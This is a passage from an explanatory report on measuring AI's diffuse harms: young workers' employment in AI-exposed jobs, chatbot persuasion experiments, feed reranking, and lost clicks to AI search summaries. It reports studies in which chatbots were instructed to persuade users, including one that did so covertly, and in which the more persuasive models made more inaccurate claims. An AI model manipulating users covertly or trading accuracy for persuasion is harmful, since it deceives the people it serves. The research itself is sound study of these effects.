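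For harms such as lost jobs, AI's effects on non-users can even reverse the result of comparing them with users. If applicants who use AI get jobs that would otherwise have gone to applicants who don't, a researcher could conclude that AI protects people from unemployment even if it created no jobs. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with vaccines, which also protect the neighbours of vaccinated people, so they compare whole communities. Braghieri and colleagues could do this because Facebook reached colleges one at a time. ChatGPT opened to most of the world at once, so researchers had few communities without it to use for comparison.

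## Payroll data on AI and employment

Language models can do much more of a copywriter's job than of a roofer's, so economists who study AI and jobs compare occupations instead of communities. They use payroll records to check whether employment has fallen in occupations with high exposure scores.

### How economists score occupations

Most of this research uses scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They started from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and had GPT-4 rate the tasks. As Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explain, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require additional software. The score is the weighted share of an occupation's tasks:

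exposure = (tasks for the model alone + ½ × tasks that need extra software) / all tasks

If a model alone could halve the time a bookkeeper needs for eight of 20 tasks, and could do the same for six more with extra software, those six count at half weight and the bookkeeper's score is (8 + 3)/20, or 0.55.

Economists look to the Anthropic Economic Index for evidence of what people use AI for. The index matches conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to occupational tasks. It also separates automation, in which a user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, in which the user works on it with the model. It covers only Claude users.

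Economists then rank the occupations by exposure and divide them into fifths. The fifths contain equal numbers of occupations but very different numbers of workers. In the payroll sample used for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the most exposed fifth accounted for 38.3% of employment in November 2022 and the least exposed for 6.4%.

### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

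Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, applied the scores to records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ over 26 million US workers. Their sample follows a fixed set of firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, so clients joining or leaving ADP cannot be mistaken for changes in employment. The August 2026 revision covers January 2021 to June 2026.

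Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, one had 89 at the end and the other 110:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and total employment of young workers fell by only 1.9%. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

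Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. This is evidence against a collapse in demand for the whole occupation, which would normally have cut older workers' jobs too. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, while their rate of leaving jobs fell in both groups, so it would mostly not show up in layoff announcements. Base pay hardly diverged.

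Employment among young workers fell most in occupations where people used Claude to automate tasks, while using it to augment work had no such association. One possible reason is that language models reproduce textbook knowledge well, and beginners rely mostly on that knowledge, whereas experienced workers also know things nobody has written down.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, describes the findings as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI". It gives three reasons for caution: education, trends that began before ChatGPT, and the make-up of the sample.

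Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most. Before adjustment, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap was 9 points. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, which was not statistically significant.

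Which figure is better depends on why graduates' jobs declined. If the pandemic left new graduates less prepared for work, education is a confounder and the adjustment rightly removes it. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

The sample also overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. In professional, information and financial services, the two gaps are similar, at 21 and 23 points. The sources differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows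 young employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration may explain part of the difference. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at new or small firms that the payroll sample leaves out.

### Interest rates

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), a paper by two Google economists, found that online job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates at that time, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Almost half of the fall in employment among young workers in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023. Businesses had been able to build ChatGPT into their own software only since March 2023, and few could have reorganised their work around it so quickly.

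Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how a general hiring freeze could look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it neither hires nor dismisses anyone. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. In line with this account, ads for junior jobs in exposed occupations fell no faster than ads for senior jobs.

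To test the interest-rate explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes. The most sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the 18-point decline almost unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

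The test's designers acknowledge that its sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss how the 2022 interest-rate increases affected software firms and banks. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, uses a different method and attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025 to monetary policy.

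The Google economists have a stronger case on timing. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported estimates that removed the effects of anything that influenced a whole firm's hiring, such as a shortage of cash. In those estimates, the decline among exposed young workers became notable only in 2024, and the researchers accepted that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The 19% gap is measured from November 2022, so it probably includes some losses that AI did not cause. The within-firm estimates are also less stable than the raw gap, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found when they improved their data processing for the August revision.

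### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains the decline. It uses records of 243 million new hires, far more than the ADP sample includes, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It estimates the effects of remote work and AI exposure together, which essentially means comparing occupations that are alike in one respect and differ in the other. The association between remote work and reduced hiring of beginners remained, while the association with AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

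When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll analysis, the 18-point decline shrank only to 15 points. They also found a gap among occupations that people cannot easily do from home. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, have relatively high AI exposure but usually work on site, so remote work is an unlikely reason for employers to stop hiring them.

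When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement seems to come mainly from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and advertisements, and classify a hire as junior by role, while the payroll study uses age. Payroll records include people who never post a profile, but only if they work for an ADP client, so neither source is clearly better.

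The effects of remote work and AI may also be hard to separate in principle. Firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If working remotely made it easier to hand tasks to AI, adjusting for remote work would remove part of AI's effect from the estimate, just as adjusting for education might. Lambert and Schindler, quoted by the University of Warwick, want detailed data on which workplaces use AI so that researchers can separate the two.

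### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Employment in more and less exposed jobs had already diverged before November 2022, so the two might not have moved together afterwards even without AI. Office work held up better than most work in the first months of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points, reversing the earlier gain and leaving it about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

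Exposed jobs had returned to their normal position relative to other jobs by about November 2022, so the end of the pandemic boom cannot explain the decline since then, though it does obscure when a new cause began to drive the decline.

The decline also appears in government records, so it is not limited to ADP's clients. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker finds that hires of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Ten quarters later, employment in this group was down 12% after statistical adjustment. However, hiring fell before employers had much time to adopt the technology, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some of the adjusted trends in Tucker's data may predate ChatGPT.

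Meng and Chen applied the exposure scores to two recessions that occurred long before generative AI. They compared employment in exposed and other industries among workers aged 22 to 24, and then divided out the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. Their results for 21 states, converted from logarithms to percentages, are:

| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
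|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young workers, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older workers, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older workers, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' relative change in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

AI cannot have caused the losses in the first two columns, so young workers in exposed industries can suffer a relative loss of this size without AI. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot use their data to attribute the recent decline to generative AI.

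The recent episode still differs from an ordinary recession. Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both earlier periods, but their employment seems to have held steady or grown this time. Meng and Chen also repeated the calculation for 30 overlapping three-year periods outside the 2007–2009 recession. The relative change mostly stayed between −8% and +9%, so a fall of 16% is unusual without a recession. These young workers were hit about as hard as they would have been in a recession, but the comparison does not identify the cause.

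Meng and Chen used a monthly household survey and dated the decline differently. They found almost no relative fall through June 2025, then a fall of about 12% from July 2025 to September 2026. That timing would fit improving AI better than interest rates that rose in 2022. But the 12% estimate is fragile, since it drops to 2% when every combination of occupation and state counts equally.

### Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't

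Exposure scores cannot show whether the employers that stopped hiring beginners were the ones using AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check this directly because ADP's data do not identify firms. They instead compared states and found that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. Those states may have other things in common, such as large technology industries, so the comparison only modestly supports a causal link.

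Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used US résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they found that junior employment fell sharply at the adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. Tasks that AI can do were also disappearing from advertisements for junior posts, a change that remote work and interest rates would not obviously cause.

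Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached the opposite conclusion in Denmark. The Lab reports that they found the same decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but that changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the employer encouraged AI use. This is the most direct challenge to the AI explanation, because if AI were driving the decline, the decline should be larger at firms that encourage its use.

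Both results could be correct. Danish employees may use AI whether or not their employer encourages them, which would blur the comparison. In the United States, firms choose when to adopt AI, and those already planning to employ fewer beginners might adopt it first. That choice can also bias an estimate in the other direction. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a study of AI spending in which employment at adopting firms grew 10% over two years, but growing firms may have more money to spend on software.

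Comparisons between firms also miss effects that pass through competition. If an accounting firm uses AI to lower its prices and wins clients from a rival without it, the rival may stop hiring graduates, and comparing the two firms would then make AI look good for employment.

### Why total employment looks normal

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, used the US household survey and found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. Its later study, which accounted for other differences between more and less exposed occupations, found no relationship. Unemployment figures show no sign of general job losses either. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR.

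These results are consistent with the payroll gap because the workers affected are a small group. In the ADP data, people aged 22 to 25 made up about 7.4% of employment in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths, so this group was about 4.2% of all workers. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point difference between an 11% fall and a 10% rise, it would have reduced total employment by about 0.9%. A household survey could easily miss a change that small, spread over three and a half years.

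The Yale result rules out, for now, the claim that AI has caused a large fall in employment across the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree, and in their sample employment rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

### From a gap to a number of jobs

A percentage gap does not say how many jobs are missing. To calculate that, one needs the number of exposed young workers at the start and an assumption about how many there would have been without AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives 4.6 million workers for its version of the ADP sample, which differs slightly from the one in the paper. Using the shares above, the number of exposed young workers in November 2022 was roughly:

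4,600,000 × 0.074 × 0.57 ≈ 194,000

If their employment had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, there would be about 41,000 more jobs:

194,000 × (1.10 − 0.89) ≈ 41,000

The 19% is a share of what employment would have been after the growth, so applying it to 194,000 would give too low a figure, 37,000. About 21,000 of the 41,000 are jobs that existed in November 2022 and have since been lost, and the rest are jobs that were never created.

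| Share of the gap due to AI | Jobs missing from the sample because of AI |
|---|---|
| All | 41,000 |
| Half | 20,000 |
| None | 0 |

The studies do not establish which row is right. The middle row is based on the finding that adjusting for education roughly halved the estimate, but the remainder is not necessarily due to AI. Scaling these figures up to the whole US workforce would be a mistake, because the national survey showed a much smaller gap than the payroll sample did.

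Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not necessarily mean 41,000 people are out of work, because some may have taken other jobs. For example, suppose there are 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed jobs, and AI leads ten people to take the less exposed kind instead. The groups now number 90 and 110, and the gap is 1 − 90/110, or 18%, although everyone is employed. The calculation double-counts each person who moves, as a loss in exposed jobs and as growth in the others.

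Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers were no more likely than before to switch between more and less exposed occupations, so movement by people already in work is an unlikely explanation. But a graduate who cannot find an office job and starts out as a home health aide has not switched occupations, because they had no earlier job.

The net job loss could be much smaller if many young workers took less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, exposed occupations lost about six jobs and less exposed ones gained about four. If all four went to people who would otherwise have had exposed jobs, the net loss would be about two jobs per 100, or 6,500 in the sample instead of 41,000. The people who took those four jobs would have work, though perhaps at lower pay or without the training they had hoped for, and measuring that harm would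 require following their earnings for years.

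## Experiments and website records on public discourse

Public discourse has no unit of measurement with a meaning as fairly consistent as that of a job in payroll studies. People who say AI has degraded discourse may mean that citizens believe more falsehoods, treat opponents with more hostility, read a narrower range of views or trust less of what they read. They may also mean that fewer organisations can afford to report the news.

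| Possible decline | Common measures | Why the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| More false beliefs | Survey questions with known answers, or confidence in a false statement from 0 to 100 | The researcher chooses which falsehoods to ask about |
| More hostility | Feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), or counts of abusive posts | Abuse also falls when people stop discussing politics |
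| Less variety | Similarity of texts in wording or meaning | Texts may agree because they are all correct |
| Less trust | Surveys about trust in news, elections or other people | Distrust of an unreliable source is healthy |
| Less money for reporting | Website visits, advertising income, number of journalists | A site can lose visitors without cutting any reporting |

Researchers have not agreed on an index that combines these measures, partly because the same use of AI can improve one measure and worsen another. A chatbot that correctly tells a voter what the town council decided reduces false beliefs. But if the voter then skips the local newspaper's website, the newspaper loses some of the income that paid a reporter to attend the meeting. An index would show a gain or a loss depending on how its designer weighted the two effects.

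### Chatbots instructed to persuade

Most of the experiments test whether a chatbot can change people's opinions. Participants state their view on an issue, and researchers randomly assign some to talk with a chatbot instructed to change that view and the rest to have a conversation about a neutral topic. Everyone then states their view again. Because assignment is random, the groups do not differ systematically in age, education or party loyalty, so these traits cannot explain why one group's opinions changed more.

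*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such study. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. A persuasive conversation lasted nine minutes on average and moved agreement with a policy by about nine points on a 100-point scale. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

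The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models instructed to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will manipulate people through their personal data. Extra training had a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a participant most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, which matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The researchers warn that people with little computing power could use such methods to build highly persuasive chatbots, although the second model in this experiment was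 a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's service.

More persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points. In those conditions a conversation contained 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Multiplying the averages gives a rough number of inaccurate claims per conversation:

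most persuasive: 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

average: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

The false claims do not seem to explain why the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy seems to fall because a model that makes more claims runs out of well-supported ones, though the experiments did not test that explanation directly.

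Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support towards the model's candidate by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a *Nature* commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025). In an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than ten points, although Scientific American reports that only about 500 people took part. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. That figure is only loosely comparable, since someone can move three points towards a candidate without changing their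 vote.

How much of this persuasion counts as AI's effect depends on what a campaign would have done without AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, but they moved opinions by 8.3 points while the chatbots moved them by 12.9. If the campaign would otherwise have hired equally good debaters, AI accounts for only the 4.6-point difference. If it would have contacted nobody, AI accounts for all 12.9 points. The second case is usually more realistic for a mass campaign, because no party could hire enough debaters this good to talk to a million voters.

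The chatbots' advantage came from how fast they produced text. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the chatbot to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

A change of opinion is also a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked UK adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and strategies that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while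 the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A study that measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot that gets existing supporters to act.

### AI that corrects beliefs or calms arguments

Chatbots can also reduce false beliefs by supplying relevant facts quickly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a chatbot argue against it. Across two experiments with 2,193 people, the researchers removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. The chatbot still reduced belief when participants knew it would try to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent a single message instead of holding a conversation. It was much less effective only when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoning. A review of nine trials, cited by Velez and colleagues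 in the field experiment described below, found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

AI can also make arguments between people less hostile. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant suggested ways for some participants in a political argument to reword a message before sending it. They could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. The assistance improved the quality of the conversations and made participants more willing to respect their opponents' right to a say.

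These results rule out a single "emission factor" for false beliefs or hostility from AI conversations. The same model can spread or correct a falsehood depending on its instructions, so estimating the net effect requires knowing how often people use it for each purpose.

### The same chatbots in ordinary use

Participants in most of these experiments were paid to discuss politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people can talk about whatever they like. The researchers built a service similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, some participants received a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject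 came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the difference in support was about one percentage point for the secret method (with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 points) and 21 points for the open one.

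The gap is roughly tenfold, and part of it arose because many participants never encountered the argument. Being assigned the secret persuader raised the share who heard its argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on those who heard it because of their assignment:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Low exposure therefore explains a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five reflects differences between the conversations. In the secret version, the sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Some participants had also heard the argument weeks before the final survey, so part of its effect may have worn off.

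Velez and colleagues chose the issue because it fits easily into conversations about work and money. Even so, only a third of the group had encountered it after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, which raised the share to 60%. Participants whose chatbot secretly tried to persuade them rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried to persuade its users more forcefully might lose some of them.

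People seldom discuss elections with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which 0.51% were about elections or voting and 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. When people bring up politics, they mostly want practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that seeking information, writing and processing documents account for 89.5% of users' turns in political conversations. However, Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* finds that people seek more political information near elections, when a change in their views could matter most.

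The field experiment is the best available evidence about a chatbot that occasionally inserts an argument, but it does not set an upper limit on what a company could do. The researchers kept the secret instructions restrained and did not train the model to be more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. A company could tilt answers on many subjects at once for years, although outside auditors would then have more chances to notice.

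### Experiments on social media feeds

AI also influences public debate by determining which posts people see. Social media companies use machine learning to rank posts, usually to keep people reading and responding, and critics say this favours anger.

One way to measure a platform's effect is to pay people to leave it. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to study about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. They paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and compared them with people who left for only one week. Leaving either platform had almost no effect on how strongly people disliked the other party or whether they thought the election was legitimate. People who left Facebook seemed to know less about the news, but may also have believed fewer false stories. Whether Facebook helped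 or harmed them on an index of discourse quality could depend on the weight given to each.

In another of the 2020 experiments, users kept their accounts but saw posts in chronological order for three months. This also had no significant effect on polarisation. The chronological feed contained less uncivil content on Facebook but more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these changes may have offset one another.

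Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed a single feature of the feed on X, formerly Twitter. They built a browser extension that reordered posts without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic measures. For ten days, the extension moved these posts up for some users and down for others, without deleting any. Northeastern University reports that users who saw more of the hostile posts became about two points cooler towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer became about two points warmer.

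The experiment is good evidence of general causation, since the order of posts alone affected hostility. It does not measure how much hostility X's own ranking has caused, because the comparison group used X's ordinary feed. To estimate that, researchers would have to decide what the feed would look like without the company's algorithm, and a chronological feed is only one possibility. Both kinds of experiment also change what individuals see but not the society around them, a weakness Haidt sees in trials of quitting social media. If Facebook has made politicians more hostile, people who leave it still hear those politicians on television, so the experiment does not measure that effect.

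### From one conversation to an election

An experiment measures the effect on someone who receives a message. To estimate the effect on an election, one also needs to know how many people receive it, how long the effect lasts and what the other side does:

votes moved = voters × share reached × share persuaded × share of effect remaining on polling day × share left after rival campaigns

Consider an invented country with 10 million voters, in which one party runs a persuasive chatbot. Both columns use assumptions that somebody could defend:

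| | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who talk to the chatbot | 20% | 1% |
| Of those, share who change their vote | 10% | 3% |
| Effect remaining on polling day | 40% | One-third |
| Effect left after rival campaigns | 100% | 50% |
| **Votes moved** | **80,000** | **500** |

The high estimate is 160 times the low one. Reach accounts for a factor of 20. The share persuaded, which the experiments come closest to measuring, accounts for a factor of about three, so more experiments on paid participants would narrow the range only a little. Records of how many voters talk to such chatbots would narrow it far more, but only the companies that run the chatbots have them.

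A weak effect on many people can move as many votes as a strong effect on a few. Suppose half of the 10 million voters use an assistant that secretly favours one side, and it shifts the vote among them by one percentage point, the same as the shift in support for basic income. That would move 50,000 votes. If the margin of error from the field experiment also applied, the true figure could be from 80,000 votes lost to 185,000 gained. An experiment with a few thousand participants is too small to rule out an effect that could decide a close election.

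Rival campaigns can cancel each other's effect on the vote without cancelling the other harms. If two parties each reach two million voters with equally persuasive chatbots, the election result may not change. But if every conversation contains 6.6 inaccurate claims, voters will have received about 26 million of them. A researcher who measured only vote shares would find no harm, even though voters received twice as many inaccurate claims as they would have from a single chatbot.

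Effects on people who never use a chatbot make the total still harder to estimate. A voter persuaded by a chatbot may then persuade a relative, adding to the number of votes changed. People who hear that chatbots manipulate voters may trust elections less, even if the manipulation has little effect. Experiments that pay strangers to take part exclude these effects by design.

### Clicks lost to AI summaries

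Website records can show what happens to millions of people outside experiments, but only with a suitable comparison. The most closely studied example is Google's AI Overviews, summaries introduced in 2024 that appear above many search results. If people read the summary instead of visiting the websites it draws on, publishers may lose advertising income and subscribers.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one, a relative difference of 47%. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one.

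A rival explanation is that the searches were different. Google displays summaries more often for questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound might not click on anything, with or without AI. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. The gap remained significant, though it was smaller for longer searches. They say their data cannot establish causation. They collected the results pages in April, several weeks after the searches, so some summaries may have appeared or disappeared in between. If these errors were random, they would tend to make the two groups look more alike.

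When Pew Research Center published the first results in July 2025, Google objected that the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative, PPC Land reported. A randomised experiment has since answered much of the objection to the method. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University recruited 1,065 people who used Chrome on a desktop computer, according to PPC Land. For two weeks in early 2026, a browser extension removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without a click by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements did not change, and people with summaries did not report a better experience.

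The two estimates, 47% and 39.8%, are close, which suggests that differences between searches explain only a small part of the gap. They come from different dates and participants, so they may be close partly by chance, and neither necessarily applies to phones. But this is one of the strongest causal findings about any diffuse harm that people blame on AI, and a single company controls the product.

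The loss per search is much larger than the loss in a publisher's total traffic from Google, because many searches have no summary. If summaries appear on 18% of searches, and those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks as the rest, the total loss is:

0.18 × 39.8% ≈ 7%

If summaries appeared on half of all searches, the loss would be about 20%. Publishers of recipes or medical advice could lose more than average, and publishers of breaking news could lose less.

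Publishers have reported much larger losses. Business Insider's traffic from search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI Overviews can explain only part of that fall, because Google introduced them about two years after the fall began. Other possible causes include changes in how Google ranks websites, readers moving to social media, and people asking ChatGPT instead of searching. The shift to ChatGPT would also be an effect of AI, but of OpenAI's product rather than Google's.

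The same article cites an estimate that 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. That figure also should be compared with the rate before Google added AI summaries, because Google had already displayed weather forecasts, maps and extracts from websites for years.

An exact count of lost clicks would not show how much reporting has disappeared. A site that relies on advertising loses income with every missed visit, but a newspaper that relies on subscriptions may lose little when a casual visitor stays away. Some of the missing visits would have gone to sites that employ no reporters. To estimate lost reporting from lost clicks, researchers would need publishers' accounts and a record of which jobs they cut for lack of search traffic. If a newspaper dismisses its only city hall reporter, residents who never read it are also affected, because officials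 have less reason to fear exposure.

### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced in October 2025 that human visits to the site had fallen about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often with material from Wikipedia, and young people's preference for social video.

This year-on-year comparison has no control group, so it cannot separate the two causes. The Foundation had also reclassified traffic from March to August 2025, after finding that many apparently human visits that spring came from automated programs disguised as people. If similar programs went unnoticed in 2024, that year's figure was too high and part of the decline results from the change in measurement.

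Liang Lyu and colleagues (2025) used a difference-in-differences design to compare Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers with articles that did not. After ChatGPT's release, views and edits fell more for the similar articles, at least among popular, fairly new ones. A general drift towards video would not obviously cause that pattern, although interest in those subjects might have faded faster for other reasons. The comparison also misses people who have stopped visiting Wikipedia altogether.

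Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has lost far more of its activity. Users asked roughly 200,000 questions a month at its peak around 2014, and fewer than 10,000 a month by the end of 2025. ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause because it answers programming questions immediately, but the decline began years before its release. Many questions had already been answered, and newcomers complained that moderators were hostile and closed their questions.

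Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) accounted for Stack Overflow's earlier decline by comparing it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Some Russian and Chinese programmers used ChatGPT anyway, which would make the estimate too low. The war in Ukraine could also have changed how Russian programmers used their site, but it would not explain the difference from the mathematics forums.

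The 25% figure covers only the first six months, and the comparison becomes less useful as AI improves at mathematics and more people in Russia and China use it. A missing question is also not always a harm, since a programmer who gets a correct answer from a chatbot in ten seconds is better off than one who waits an hour for a stranger. The people harmed are those who would later have found the stranger's answer through a search, because they can't read a private chatbot conversation and no one else can check it for mistakes. To measure the net effect, researchers would need to know how many of the missing questions would have produced an answer that others used, and whether those people can now get an equally good one from AI.

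## What employers, users and incident databases report

Payroll records and website logs show what changed but not why, so researchers have to infer the cause. Asking the people involved is more direct. Employers often give a reason when they cut jobs, and people who think an AI system has harmed them can report it to a public database.

### Counting layoffs by the reason given

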